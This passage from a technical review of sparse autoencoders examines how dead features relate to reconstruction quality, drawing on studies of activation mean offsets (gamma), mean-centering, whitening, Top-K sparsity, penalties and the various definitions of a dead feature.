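| Gemma-2-2B, 13 | Global | 68.8% | 0.0% | +5.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Global | 60.2% | 0.0% | +6.7 |

FVE rises in every row. On Qwen, it rises most where the dead fraction falls most, by about 0.15 to 0.18 points for each percentage-point drop in the dead fraction. Three layers are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern is roughly what the lost-capacity view would predict.

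The largest gain is unlikely to be due to chance. With three seeds at Qwen's layer 27, the global variant reached an FVE of 0.737 and the standard encoder 0.657, and seeds of the same encoder differed by less than 0.001. Slower learning by the standard encoder doesn't fully explain the gain either, because after 500 million tokens at that layer, the global variant still had 2.39 times as many live features and an FVE 6.3 points higher.

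A larger dictionary didn't make up for the standard encoder's dead features. Tripling its size at the same L0 raised the dead fraction from 77.4% to 89.4%. The number of live features rose only from about 3,700 to about 5,200, so most of the added features died too.

In the Gemma runs, the cosine encoder gave both more even usage and higher FVE than the standard encoder, which also bears on the possible trade-off between reconstruction and even usage in Baker and Li's experiments. The Gini coefficient was about 0.65 with the cosine encoder, compared with 0.875 to 0.906 with the standard encoder. Part of this difference is automatic if the coefficient covers the whole dictionary, because each dead feature then counts as completely unused. Excluding dead features would lower the standard encoder's coefficient to about 0.69 to 0.76, which is closer to the cosine encoder's but still less even.

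There are also reasons for caution. The global variant did slightly worse than the standard encoder at Qwen's layer 18, where 85.3% of its features died. Its results on Gemma also seem to depend on training details that the paper doesn't state, because in a separate sweep at layer 13, with the same dictionary size and number of tokens, it left 41% of features dead instead of none. The scoring rule isn't quite the only difference between the encoders. The standard encoder's vectors start at a tenth of the length of the decoder's, which might affect how many features die early in training, although the paper doesn't test this.

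### Do the live features explain the improvement?

Cosine scoring might improve reconstruction directly and keep features alive only as a side effect. The runs with AuxK are some evidence against this, because the two encoders had almost the same FVE once both kept nearly all their features alive. The comparison isn't exact, because the AuxK runs also used a larger dictionary (65,536 features) and more training tokens (500 million) than the runs without AuxK.

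The two dictionaries still differed in what their features respond to. The single best feature for recognising a labelled concept, such as the language of a text, had an average accuracy of 0.667 in the standard dictionary and 0.813 in the per-feature cosine dictionary. Most of the standard dictionary's live features had no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and 86% of these unmatched features' activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. So the standard dictionary's live features were enough to match the cosine dictionary's FVE, but many seem to have tracked vector length more than the text's content.

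A failed version of the cosine encoder is a more direct test of lost capacity. It gives each feature an independent exponent $a_i$, without the shared $a_{\text{base}}$. At Qwen's layer 27, this started a cascade:

1. Some features receive slightly larger gradients early in training, by chance, and fire more often.
2. Their exponents grow, which raises their scores on long activation vectors.
3. The higher scores raise the threshold that a feature has to pass to win a place in the batch.
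4. Features below the threshold stop receiving gradients from the reconstruction loss and die.

About 43,000 features died within 500 training steps, even with AuxK on. At the end, 83.4% of the 65,536 features were dead and FVE was 0.721. With the shared $a_{\text{base}}$, the figures were 0.4% and 0.772. Both versions use cosine scores, so switching from dot products can't explain the difference. The shared exponent may have helped in other ways, for instance by adjusting all the scores to the length of the activations early on. But losing five sixths of the dictionary lowered FVE by a noticeable but modest 5 points, which fits the scaling-law calculation well.

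Bad reconstruction can also kill features. The simplest cosine encoder has no learned scale, so apart from a bias its scores can't exceed 1, but it has to reproduce activation vectors with lengths between about 64 and 400. After 5 million tokens, this encoder had an FVE of 0.009 and 97% of its features were dead. According to the paper, the mismatch in scale dominated the error and left the features with almost no gradient to improve their directions. One learned scale for all features raised FVE to 0.449 and lowered the dead fraction to 76%. High error and many dead features occur together here, as the lost-capacity view predicts, but if the paper's explanation is right, the error came first.

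### The first version of Baker and Li's study

The first version of Baker and Li's study, from September 2025, seemed to support the lost-capacity view. They compared a variational SAE with a Top-K SAE on Pythia-70M and attributed the variational SAE's slightly worse reconstruction to its many dead features. In a forum post the month before, Baker, Li and colleagues (2025) had reported that the variational design degraded performance. The current version of the study is evidence against the lost-capacity view, because the arms that reconstruct better have more near-dead features.

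The two versions use different experiments. The first compares SAEs trained on Pythia-70M, while the arms in the current version use GELU-1L, a smaller network, with up to 13 seeds each. Probably the most important difference is that the first version doesn't mention AuxK. In the current version's appendix, the variational SAE trained on Pythia-70M without AuxK has 1,474 of its 8,192 features live, and it is compared with a plain Top-K SAE that did have AuxK.

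These may well be the SAEs from the first version, or similar ones. Histograms in the first version show 1,227 features for the variational SAE and 6,970 for the Top-K SAE. The text gives a dictionary size of 2,048, which is too small for 6,970 features, but 8,192 would fit. But the live counts of 1,227 and 1,474 don't match, so the connection isn't certain.

If it holds, the original comparison used a remedy for dead features in only one of the two SAEs, which could explain much of the difference in dead features that the first version attributed to the variational penalty. It also isn't clear that the dead features caused the worse reconstruction, because the penalty also reduces the activations of live features. Training a variational SAE with AuxK on Pythia-70M would help separate these effects.

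The current version removes this problem by using AuxK in all its main arms. However, its correlation is mostly about features that rarely fire, while the first version was about features that had died, so both findings could be right.

### When reviving a feature doesn't help

The lost-capacity view treats live features as interchangeable, but a revived feature lowers the error only if it does something that the existing features can't. In a Top-K SAE it also has to take a place from another feature. Suppose revived feature $i$ replaces feature $j$ on one token. Let $e$ be the residual before the change, and assume that feature $j$ had its best possible activation, that the other activations stay the same, and that feature $i$ receives its best activation too. If that activation is positive, the squared error falls by

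$$\big[d_i \cdot (e + f_j d_j)\big]^2 - f_j^2$$

If the revived feature duplicates feature $j$, then $d_i = d_j$. Because $f_j$ was already the best activation, $d_j \cdot e = 0$. The formula then gives $f_j^2 - f_j^2 = 0$, so the dictionary has one more live feature but the same error.

The toy SAE shows that the useful range can be narrow. It reconstructs $(3,\ 0.5,\ 2)$ with features 1 and 3, leaving a residual of $(0,\ 0.5,\ 0)$ and a squared error of 0.25. The table shows the effect of replacing feature 3 with a revived feature.

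| Direction of the revived feature | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), a copy of feature 3 | 0 |
| (0, 0.24, 0.97), a mixture of feature 3 and the residual | 0.25 |
| (0, 1, 0), the direction of the residual | −3.75 |

The last row matters for AuxK, which trains dead features to reproduce the residual. Even a feature that does this perfectly on this token can't help, because its score of 0.5 is too low for it to be selected, and it would have to displace a feature that explains far more of the vector. It becomes useful only on tokens where the second component is large enough for the feature to be selected.

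How often a feature fires also matters. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 and removes a tenth of the error each time lowers the average error by about one part in a million. It would take 10,000 such features to lower it by 1%. They would all count as live in a large enough sample.

Another set of runs in *Size Doesn't Matter* suggests that many revived features add little. All the runs used AuxK, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 80, at layer 18 of Qwen. In the rows marked "unit length", the encoder still uses dot products, but every encoder vector has length 1. AbsTopK keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, so activations can be negative.

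| Selection rule | Encoder | Dead | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | Standard | 91.7% | 0.641 |
| Top-K | Standard, unit length | 80.5% | 0.680 |
| Top-K | Cosine | 6.1% | 0.711 |
| AbsTopK | Standard | 92.4% | 0.636 |
| AbsTopK | Standard, unit length | 0.0% | 0.670 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine | 6.2% | 0.692 |

Compared with the standard encoder, both alternatives have fewer dead features and a higher FVE under either rule. But the size of the FVE gain is only weakly related to the number of additional live features. With Top-K, unit-length encoder vectors kept about 7,300 more features alive and raised FVE by 3.9 points. With AbsTopK, they kept about 60,600 more alive but raised FVE by only 3.4 points. The cosine encoder had an even higher FVE under AbsTopK, although about 4,000 of its features were dead. The paper doesn't report whether the additional live features were duplicates or rarely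 fired, but either would explain why so many of them added so little to FVE.

One objection to Chaudhry and colleagues' comparison was that a Top-K baseline with AuxK might have had few dead features. The first row also complicates that objection, because its Top-K model used AuxK and more than nine tenths of its features still died. The paper's explanation is that a few features with long encoder vectors were selected on most tokens, which kept the others from being selected. AuxK evidently works with some training recipes and not with others.

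The dead fraction also does not determine how well the surviving features reconstruct. Two other failed designs at Qwen's layer 27, both trained with AuxK on 50 million tokens, had almost the same share of dead features (93.2% and 93.5%), but their FVEs were 0.614 and 0.297 respectively. Only the first design could learn to scale its scores to the activations, so its few live features could come much closer to the size of the vectors they were reconstructing.

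## The view that a third factor drives both

Simon and colleagues trained Top-K SAEs on the activations of many networks, using the same settings throughout, including dictionary size and sparsity. For GPT-2, an early language model, almost no features died. For ESM3, a protein model, the dead fraction ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Since the SAE settings were the same, the difference must come from the activations.

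Results like these support a third view, that the number of dead features and reconstruction quality have no fixed relation because other factors affect both. Some factors increase both dead features and reconstruction error, so when only such a factor varies, the SAEs with fewer dead features reconstruct better. Other factors improve one measure and worsen the other. Baker and Li's L2 penalty, for example, keeps more features in use but lowers FVE. If this view is right, nobody can predict whether SAEs with fewer dead features will reconstruct better or worse without knowing what else differs between them.

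### How a large mean kills features

In Simon and colleagues' SAEs, all biases start at zero, so the first pre-activation of feature $i$ is the dot product of its encoder vector $w_i$ with the input $x$. With $\mu$ for the mean activation over all tokens, this splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same on every token, while the signal depends on the token. A large negative shift stops the feature from firing on any token, and a large positive shift makes it fire on every token.

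Suppose every input to the toy SAE had 100 added to its first coordinate. Feature 1, with direction (1, 0, 0), would fire on every token and take one of the two places. Feature 6, with direction (−1, 0, 0), would never fire. Only one place would remain for the other four features, so reconstruction would suffer too. The bias $b$ could prevent both problems by supplying the constant 100 without using a feature.

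Simon and colleagues found real activations of this kind, in which a few dimensions have large, nearly constant values on every token. They measure the problem by outlier severity,

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of the standard deviations of all the dimensions. It doesn't matter whether one dimension or several make up the mean, because only its length enters the ratio.

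### From gamma to the dead fraction

The encoder vectors start as random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the dot product of one of these with any fixed vector is approximately normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the fixed vector's length divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The shift therefore has a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across features, and a typical feature's signal has a standard deviation of about $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

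Take a feature with a shift of $-t$ and test it on $N$ tokens. It survives if the signal exceeds $t$ on at least one of them. If the signal is normal, the expected number of such tokens is

$$N \left[ 1 - \Phi\!\left( \frac{t \sqrt{d}}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} \right) \right]$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Simon and colleagues put the limit of survival where this number equals 1. That happens when $t$ is $C$ standard deviations of the signal, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The share of features with a shift beyond the limit is

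$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left( \frac{-C}{\gamma} \right)$$

The number of dimensions cancels, so the formula applies to small and large networks alike.

In a Top-K SAE with $n$ features, a positive score isn't enough, because the feature also has to rank among the $k$ largest on some token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts mostly decide the ranking and nearly the same $k$ features win every time. The bar that a feature has to clear is then almost constant, at $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations of the shift. Repeating the argument with this bar in place of zero gives

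$$P(\text{dead by Top-K}) \approx \Phi\!\left( t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma} \right)$$

This covers every feature that is never in the top $k$, including those whose scores are always negative. For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | $C/\gamma$ | Dead by ReLU | Never among the top 64 of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.26 | 0.00001 | – |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

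The last column has no value for $\gamma = 1$ because the Top-K formula is accurate only for $\gamma$ above about 3. As $\gamma$ grows, the rate of death by ReLU approaches one half, since half of all random directions point away from the mean. The rate of death by Top-K approaches $1 - k/n$, which is 99.2% here.

To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues measured $\gamma$ at 454 layers of 19 networks for language, images, proteins and genomes, and counted the dead features in untrained SAEs. Without fitting any parameters, they found a Spearman correlation between $\gamma$ and the dead fraction of 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by Top-K. The ReLU formula predicts somewhat too many deaths where the signal has heavy tails. At layer 29 of ESM3, a typical feature's largest signal in 100,000 tokens is 8.0 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, so a few extreme tokens activate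 features that the formula counts as dead.

Before computing $\gamma$, Simon and colleagues rescale every token's activation vector to the same length, which affects the result a lot. Without this step, the correlation within DINOv3-7B, a vision model, is −0.61. Rescaling is easy to defend for Top-K, where a vector's length multiplies all of a token's scores by the same number and doesn't change their order, but harder for BatchTopK, which ranks scores across all tokens in a batch and so gives more active features to tokens with longer vectors.

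These correlations are strong evidence about which features are dead before training, but an untrained SAE provides little evidence about reconstruction. To explain reconstruction quality too, $\gamma$ must also matter during training.

### Slow recovery through the bias

If a constant offset kills features, training should repair the damage by moving the bias $b$ to $\mu$. Simon and colleagues found that training does this, but often far too slowly. They used synthetic data with 50 dimensions, where each sample is a sum of 5 out of 100 known directions plus a constant in one dimension.

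At $\gamma = 20$, most of the features that had positive scores but were never selected revived within 200,000 steps. They revived because the live features' activations fell, which lowered the score needed for selection, and this happened even when the experimenters froze the bias. Features with negative scores revived only as the bias approached the mean, so they stayed dead permanently when it was frozen.

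The bias takes longer to approach the mean when the mean is larger. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At $\gamma$ near 20, it reached about 90% after 2 million steps. At $\gamma$ of 30 and above, it reached only 50–70%, and 75–90% of the features were still dead.

Part of the reason is that the gradient of an encoder weight is proportional to the input, so it grows with the offset, while the gradient of the bias does not. The live features therefore learn to reproduce the mean long before the bias does, which leaves little error to move the bias. When Simon and colleagues trained the bias alone at $\gamma = 20$, it reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps. When the features were trained too, the bias reached only 87% after a million steps.

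Recovery therefore depends on the absolute length of the mean as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures, and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ near 15 and start with about 98% of features dead, as the formula predicts. But the mean is 160 times as long in AlphaFold3. After the same amount of training, 98% of its features were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

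During revival, some other features die by ReLU, because their scores fall below zero as the features that carry the mean reduce their activations. At $\gamma = 20$ these new deaths cancelled about half of the revivals, and at $\gamma = 30$ nearly all of them. AuxK prevented most of the new deaths up to about $\gamma = 20$, by giving features a gradient while their scores were still positive. It couldn't revive features with negative scores, because the auxiliary pass also applies a ReLU. This could be one reason AuxK keeps nearly all features alive in some experiments and fails in others.

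### What removing the mean changes

The remedy, called mean-centering, is to set $b$ to the centre of the activations before training, which removes the shift from every feature at once. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, it kept dead features near zero throughout training and cut the reconstruction error by an order of magnitude. The uncentred SAE did not recover within 2 million steps. The centred SAE also found the true directions, whose average cosine similarity with the closest learned feature was 0.97, compared with 0.38 without centering.

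At layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75% of features were dead at the end of training without centering, compared with 25% with AuxK and almost none with centering. Simon and colleagues then looked for features that detected any of 187 labelled biological concepts with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.7. A centred SAE with 2,048 features detected 100 of the concepts, while an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features detected 73.

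The choice of centre can matter as much as the decision to centre. At one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, subtracting the arithmetic mean raised the initial dead fraction from 58% to 92%, because a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors pulled the mean away from the typical token. Subtracting the geometric median instead (the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors) lowered the fraction to zero.

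A large mean might raise the error only by killing features. The lost-capacity view would then still be right that dead features raise the error, and the mean would only explain why they die. The synthetic experiment can't rule this out, since centring changed the dead fraction and the error together. The toy example suggests that the mean also has a more direct effect, because features that reproduce it take places needed for other features. On ESM3, rescaling every activation vector to a standard length lowered the dead fraction to about 20%. That SAE still recognised fewer concepts than the uncentred one, so keeping features alive was evidently not enough to improve the dictionary. Whether or not the mean has a direct effect, lowering $\gamma$ should reduce both dead features and reconstruction error.

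How much $\gamma$ explains in language models is less certain. For every language model they trained SAEs on, Simon and colleagues found settings that left no features dead. But those models were small, and did not include Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3-8B, for which other researchers found that 80% or more of the features were dead. Simon and colleagues also note that Gao and colleagues already centred their activations. Up to 90% of the features in those SAEs still died without further remedies, so something other than the mean must have caused most of those deaths.

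### When variance lies in a few directions

Centering failed on one network that Simon and colleagues tested at a middle layer, the genome model Evo1. At the start of training, 96% of features were dead without centering and 73% with it. About 58% were still dead after training.

The activations of Evo1 have 4,096 dimensions, but four directions account for 99% of the variance. A feature aligned with one of those directions gets much larger scores than the others and keeps being selected over them. Simon and colleagues tested this explanation with PCA whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. Whitening brought the initial dead fraction to zero. When they increased the strength of whitening gradually, the dead fraction fell steadily and reached zero at about 60% of full strength. In the first layer of four other networks, 21–26% of features were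 also dead at the start after centering, and whitening removed those deaths too.

Concentrated variance probably has the opposite effect on reconstruction from a large mean. An SAE that reproduced only the four main directions of Evo1 would have a very good FVE, about 0.99, however many of its features were dead. Whitening also changes what the SAE learns to reconstruct, because directions that carried a thousandth of the variance now count as much as any other. An SAE trained on whitened data may therefore keep more features alive but fit the original activations less closely. Both points are inferences from the geometry, not experimental results.

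### Deaths after training starts

Simon and colleagues conclude that a large mean does its damage at initialization. *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) found that most deaths come slightly later. Norton trained SAEs with 6,144 features on activations from GPT-2 small, using a ReLU and a sparsity penalty instead of Top-K. He varied $\gamma$, which he calls the offset, by shifting all the activations along their mean direction while keeping their overall size fixed. He counted a feature as dead if it never activated on 400,000 tokens.

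The table compares his median results over five seeds with the share that Simon and colleagues' ReLU formula predicts before training. For 400,000 tokens, $C$ is about 4.56.

| Offset relative to GPT-2's own | $\gamma$ | Predicted dead at the start | Dead after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean removed) | 0 | 0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.6% | 22.8% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 10% | 83.7% |
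| 8 | 7.2 | 26% | 99.1% |

So even if all the features that started dead stayed dead, they would make up only a small part of the dead features at the end. Norton checked and found that, for the two largest offsets, most of the features that were dead at the end had been alive at the start. Most of these died within the first 50 of 20,000 training steps.

The two accounts are closer than they seem. A feature with a small positive shift counts as alive in Norton's SAEs, but in a Top-K SAE it might never be among the K most active features and so count as dead. Simon and colleagues found that training pushes many such features below zero. For one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, death by Top-K fell by 79 percentage points early in training while death by ReLU rose by 76. In an SAE without Top-K, those features would appear to have started alive and died during training.

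At a learning rate of 0.001, Norton's SAEs lost almost no features at GPT-2's own offset. At 0.003, they lost 40.7% at the same offset, but only 0.5% with the mean removed. The offset was too small to kill features at the start of training, so the deaths seem to have needed both a nonzero mean and large training steps.

Keeping the overall size of the inputs fixed also made their varying part smaller at high offsets, so the sparsity penalty was relatively stronger there. Norton repeated the experiment with a penalty matched to the varying part, and again with no penalty. The dead fraction still rose with the offset overall, although not at every step. Without a penalty, it was already high at GPT-2's own offset, which he couldn't explain. He also used no remedies for dead features.

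Most of Norton's study is about a different kind of network, but it contains a good example of one measure responding to different causes. He trained Atari-playing agents whose image encoder kept its random starting weights. The first trained layer had 64 ReLU units, and he counted a unit as live if it fired on at least 1% of screens. In Pong, subtracting the average screen lowered $\gamma$ from 23–33 to about 0.7 and raised the number of live units from 3–6 to 59–63. Every agent trained with the subtraction reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none trained without it did so in 50 million.

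In Breakout, Norton divided the learning rate of the same layer by 49. This also raised the number of live units, from 9–26 to 36–46, but the agents scored lower, whereas both liveness and performance rose when he changed the mean. The Breakout result is hard to interpret because a smaller learning rate may slow learning regardless of its effect on the units, and each changed setting had only one run per encoder.

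### Sparsity and activation penalties

Lowering $k$ should increase both the fraction of dead features and the reconstruction error. A feature needs a higher activation to be among the top $k$, and the lowest attainable error rises. At $\gamma = 4$ with 8,192 features, the formula for death by Top-K gives an initial dead fraction of 79% for $k = 256$, 91% for $k = 64$ and 97% for $k = 16$.

In trained SAEs, the effect of L0 on dead features depends on the design. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs with 4,096 features on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, at L0 values from 15 to 45. At an L0 of 15, the lowest tested, the number of dead features rose for BatchTopK SAEs and rose more for Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first 128, 512 and 2,048 features each have to reconstruct the input without the later ones. Both designs used an auxiliary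 loss. Many of the features counted as dead did fire occasionally, but too rarely to register within the window used to define dead features in training.

Two other designs in the same benchmark avoided dead features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, never had any, and L1 SAEs avoided them as long as the penalty started low and rose gradually. In a variant of the benchmark with a deeper hierarchy of concepts, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best and L1 SAEs did poorly, so two designs that avoided dead features differed widely in reconstruction even at a fixed L0.

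Evidence that $k$ affects error also comes from outside language models. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) reports a strong trade-off between $k$ and reconstruction loss in Top-K SAEs trained on GraphCast, a weather model from DeepMind. The DINOv2 results in *Beyond SAEs* are also consistent with an effect of $k$ on both reconstruction and dead features.

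Chaudhry and colleagues' Top-K SAEs on Pythia-70M are a counterexample, because they had more dead features at an L0 of 128 than at 16, even though FVE was higher at 128. So low $k$ almost always comes with high error but only tends to come with more dead features.

A penalty on activation size is a separate cause of dead features, even in SAEs that already fix $k$. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) adds the average selected activation to the loss of a Top-K SAE, with a weight of 0.01 because larger weights left only a few features alive. In Simon and colleagues' ReLU SAE, trained on Stable Diffusion 3.5, centering left no features dead at the start, but about 80% died during training with an L1 weight of 0.1.

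An L1 penalty shrinks feature activations, so it should worsen reconstruction as well as increase the number of dead features. An L2 penalty should also worsen reconstruction through shrinkage, but it seems to reduce the number of dead features. Two similar penalties can therefore produce opposite correlations between dead features and reconstruction quality.

### Learning rate, width and training length

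A high learning rate can kill features, as Norton's comparison of 0.001 and 0.003 shows, but the effect isn't the same everywhere. Simon and colleagues varied the learning rate on synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$ and give conflicting accounts of the results. According to the figure caption, centering keeps the dead fraction below 6% at every learning rate, while uncentered SAEs have more than 84% dead features at all but the highest. Elsewhere in the appendix, they write that the learning rate alone drives the dead fraction from near zero to over 90%, with or without centering. If the caption is right, a high learning rate reduced deaths in the uncentered SAEs, perhaps because the bias could reach the mean sooner.

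Reconstruction is probably best at an intermediate learning rate, since a very low rate leaves the SAE undertrained and a very high one makes training unstable. Raising the learning rate could then improve or worsen either reconstruction or the number of dead features, depending on the starting rate.

The effect of dictionary width is easier to predict because only the ratio $k/n$ enters the formula for death by Top-K. Making the dictionary four times wider therefore changes the initial dead fraction as much as dividing $k$ by four. At $\gamma = 4$ and $k = 64$, going from 8,192 to 32,768 features raises the dead fraction from 91% to 97%, but the number of live features also rises, from about 720 to about 1,130. The trained SAEs on Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern when their dictionary tripled.

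Gao and colleagues' scaling law predicts a lower error for a wider dictionary at the same $k$, so the dead fraction and reconstruction quality should both rise with width. An SAE with 1,130 live features has a larger set from which to draw its $k$ active features than one with 720.

Longer training mostly improves both measures. The error falls, and features revive as the thresholds for being selected drop and the bias approaches the mean. In the first steps, however, the number of dead features can rise while the error falls. Norton's features died mainly within 50 steps, when an SAE's error normally falls fast, so a plot of the two measures over a single run could show first a positive and then a negative correlation between dead features and reconstruction quality. At a very high $\gamma$, extra training within any realistic budget also does little to reduce the number of dead features.

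### The causes compared

When only one cause in the table varies, a minus sign means fewer dead features go with better reconstruction, and a plus sign means they go with worse. The evidence for the first row's effect on reconstruction comes from synthetic data. The reconstruction entries for concentrated variance and the learning rate are inferences. For the L2 penalty, liveness refers to near-dead features.

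| Cause | Liveness | Reconstruction | Expected correlation between dead fraction and reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger mean relative to variation (higher $\gamma$) | Lower | Worse | − |
| Variance concentrated in fewer directions | Lower | Probably better | + |
| Smaller $k$ | Usually lower | Worse | Usually − |
| Stronger L1 penalty | Lower | Worse | − |
| Stronger L2 penalty | Higher | Worse | + |
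| Higher learning rate | Often lower | Better or worse | Either |
| Wider dictionary at the same $k$ | Lower | Better | + |
| Longer training | Higher after early losses | Better | Mostly − |

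## What counts as a dead feature, and what counts as good reconstruction

Studies rarely define dead features in the same way, and their cut-offs for how often a feature has to fire differ by several orders of magnitude. The same fraction of variance explained (FVE) can also mean a good reconstruction on one network and a poor one on another. In some comparisons, whether there is a trade-off between dead features and reconstruction quality depends on the definition used.

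### How long a feature has to be silent

By most definitions, a feature is dead if it doesn't fire within a set number of tokens. Gao and colleagues use 10 million tokens. Chaudhry and colleagues use 10,000 training steps, which they estimate to be 10 to 50 million tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, uses 100,000 tokens. In Baker and Li's experiments, AuxK treats a feature as dead if it hasn't fired for 1,000 tokens, slightly less than one training batch.

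If a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and tokens are independent, the probability that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

The table shows how often a working feature would count as dead by chance.

| How often the feature fires | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 200 | 0.7% | almost never | almost never |
| 1 token in 10,000 | 90% | 0.005% | almost never |
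| 1 token in a million | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |

These errors are more common with real text. A feature for chess might fire fifty times in one article and then not again for a million tokens, so a window gives the feature fewer independent chances to fire than its length suggests.

Some features that rarely fire are highly interpretable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm sitting too high) that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. It was among the most interpretable features in the dictionary, with an F1 score of 0.97. A window of 1,000 samples would miss it 73% of the time. Across the whole dictionary, the paper reports no correlation between how often a feature fires and how interpretable it is.

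*Llama Scope* accepts about 10% of features as silent because that figure includes very rare features as well as features that failed to train. A count of silent features can't distinguish the two. Chaudhry and colleagues similarly think some features in their Llama dictionaries were silent because the training run was too short to activate them.

A long window, such as Gao and colleagues' 10 million tokens, counts a feature as live even if it fired only once, by accident. During training, a feature that has just died also counts as live until the window has passed. Baker and Li's runs lasted only about 10.2 million tokens, so with that window, AuxK would have had no dead features to work on until the run was nearly over.

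Simon and colleagues' formula for death by ReLU also depends on the window length, through the constant $C$, which grows with the number of tokens. At $\gamma = 2$, the predicted dead fraction is 6.1% for 1,000 tokens, 1.6% for 100,000 and 0.5% for 10 million, with the same SAE and activations. At $\gamma = 8$, it falls only from 35% to 26% over the same range, because most of those features are too far below zero for any window to make a difference.

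### Minimum firing rates

Other studies require a minimum firing rate. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, count a feature as alive if its activation exceeds $10^{-6}$ on at least 0.5% of 20,000 tokens. Their SAEs keep 32 features per token, so at most

$$\frac{32}{0.005} = 6{,}400$$

features can meet this standard, however large the dictionary. Their dictionaries for Pythia-160M have 49,152 features, so at least 87% have to fail. If all the features fired equally often, each would fire on 0.065% of tokens and every one would count as dead.

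The cut-off makes sense for their purpose. They train a new SAE at each stage of a language model's training and match features whose activations correlate, which is hard to do for a feature that fires only three times in the sample. But the cut-off is almost useless for measuring wasted capacity.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) counts a feature as dead if it fires on less than about 0.094% of tokens. The intended cut-off was 0.1%, but the code counted firings over 106,496 tokens and divided by 100,000. The cut-off is the same for dictionaries of 3,072 and 32,768 features, although the average feature in the larger dictionary fires less than a tenth as often.

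Baker and Li's near-dead fraction adjusts for this, because its two cut-offs are one tenth and one half of the uniform rate $k/d$, where $d$ is the number of features. In their SAEs, the cut-offs are 1.25% and 6.25% of tokens.

Baker and Li's thresholds are very high by the usual standard. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens fires about 100,000 times in Gao and colleagues' window, but is near-dead at both of Baker and Li's thresholds. Most features in their plain Top-K SAE can therefore be near-dead even though nearly all of them fire at least once in a million tokens. *Llama Scope* instead treats features that fire on more than 10% of tokens as a warning sign and aims to keep them below 2% of the dictionary. If all the features in Baker and Li's SAE fired equally often, each would fire on more than 10% of tokens.

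The table puts the cut-offs on one scale by dividing each by the uniform rate of the SAE in question.

| Cut-off | Features | $k$ | Uniform rate | Cut-off ÷ uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and Li, one firing in a million tokens | 2,048 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.000008 |
| *Llama Scope*, one firing in 100,000 tokens | 32,768 | 50 | 0.15% | 0.007 |
| Delisle and Tan, GPT-2 | 3,072 | 64 | 2.1% | 0.05 |
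| Baker and Li, tight threshold | 2,048 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.1 |
| Delisle and Tan, Llama 3.1 70B | 32,768 | 64 | 0.20% | 0.5 |
| Baker and Li, loose threshold | 2,048 | 256 | 12.5% | 0.5 |
| Stecher and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 49,152 | 32 | 0.065% | 7.7 |

In a large enough dictionary, Baker and Li's tight threshold for near-dead features would be nearly the same as Gao and colleagues' definition of dead ones. With 16 million features and $k = 32$, the uniform rate is two firings per million tokens, so the threshold, a tenth of that, is two firings per 10 million tokens.

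### A case where the thresholds disagree

Whether a trade-off exists can depend on the choice of threshold. The public variational SAE with fixed variance has the same loss as a Top-K SAE with an L2 penalty, but the two differed. To find out why, Baker and Li changed the variational SAE one implementation detail at a time until the difference disappeared. The first variant, R0, has the same penalty schedule and form of bias as the reference Top-K SAE.

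Baker and Li report differences as Cohen's $d$, the difference between two arms' means divided by the average of their standard deviations across seeds. In the table, a positive value means R0 is higher.

| Measure | R0 compared with the reference | Better arm |
|---|---|---|
| FVE | +5.7 | R0 |
| Fraction of loss recovered | +8.5 | R0 |
| Near-dead, below 0.1 of the uniform rate | +2.8 | Reference |
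| Near-dead, below 0.5 of the uniform rate | −13.0 | R0 |

R0 reconstructs better than the reference. At the tight threshold it also has more near-dead features, which looks like a trade-off. For the same trained SAEs at the loose threshold, R0 has fewer near-dead features than the reference, so it is better on both measures.

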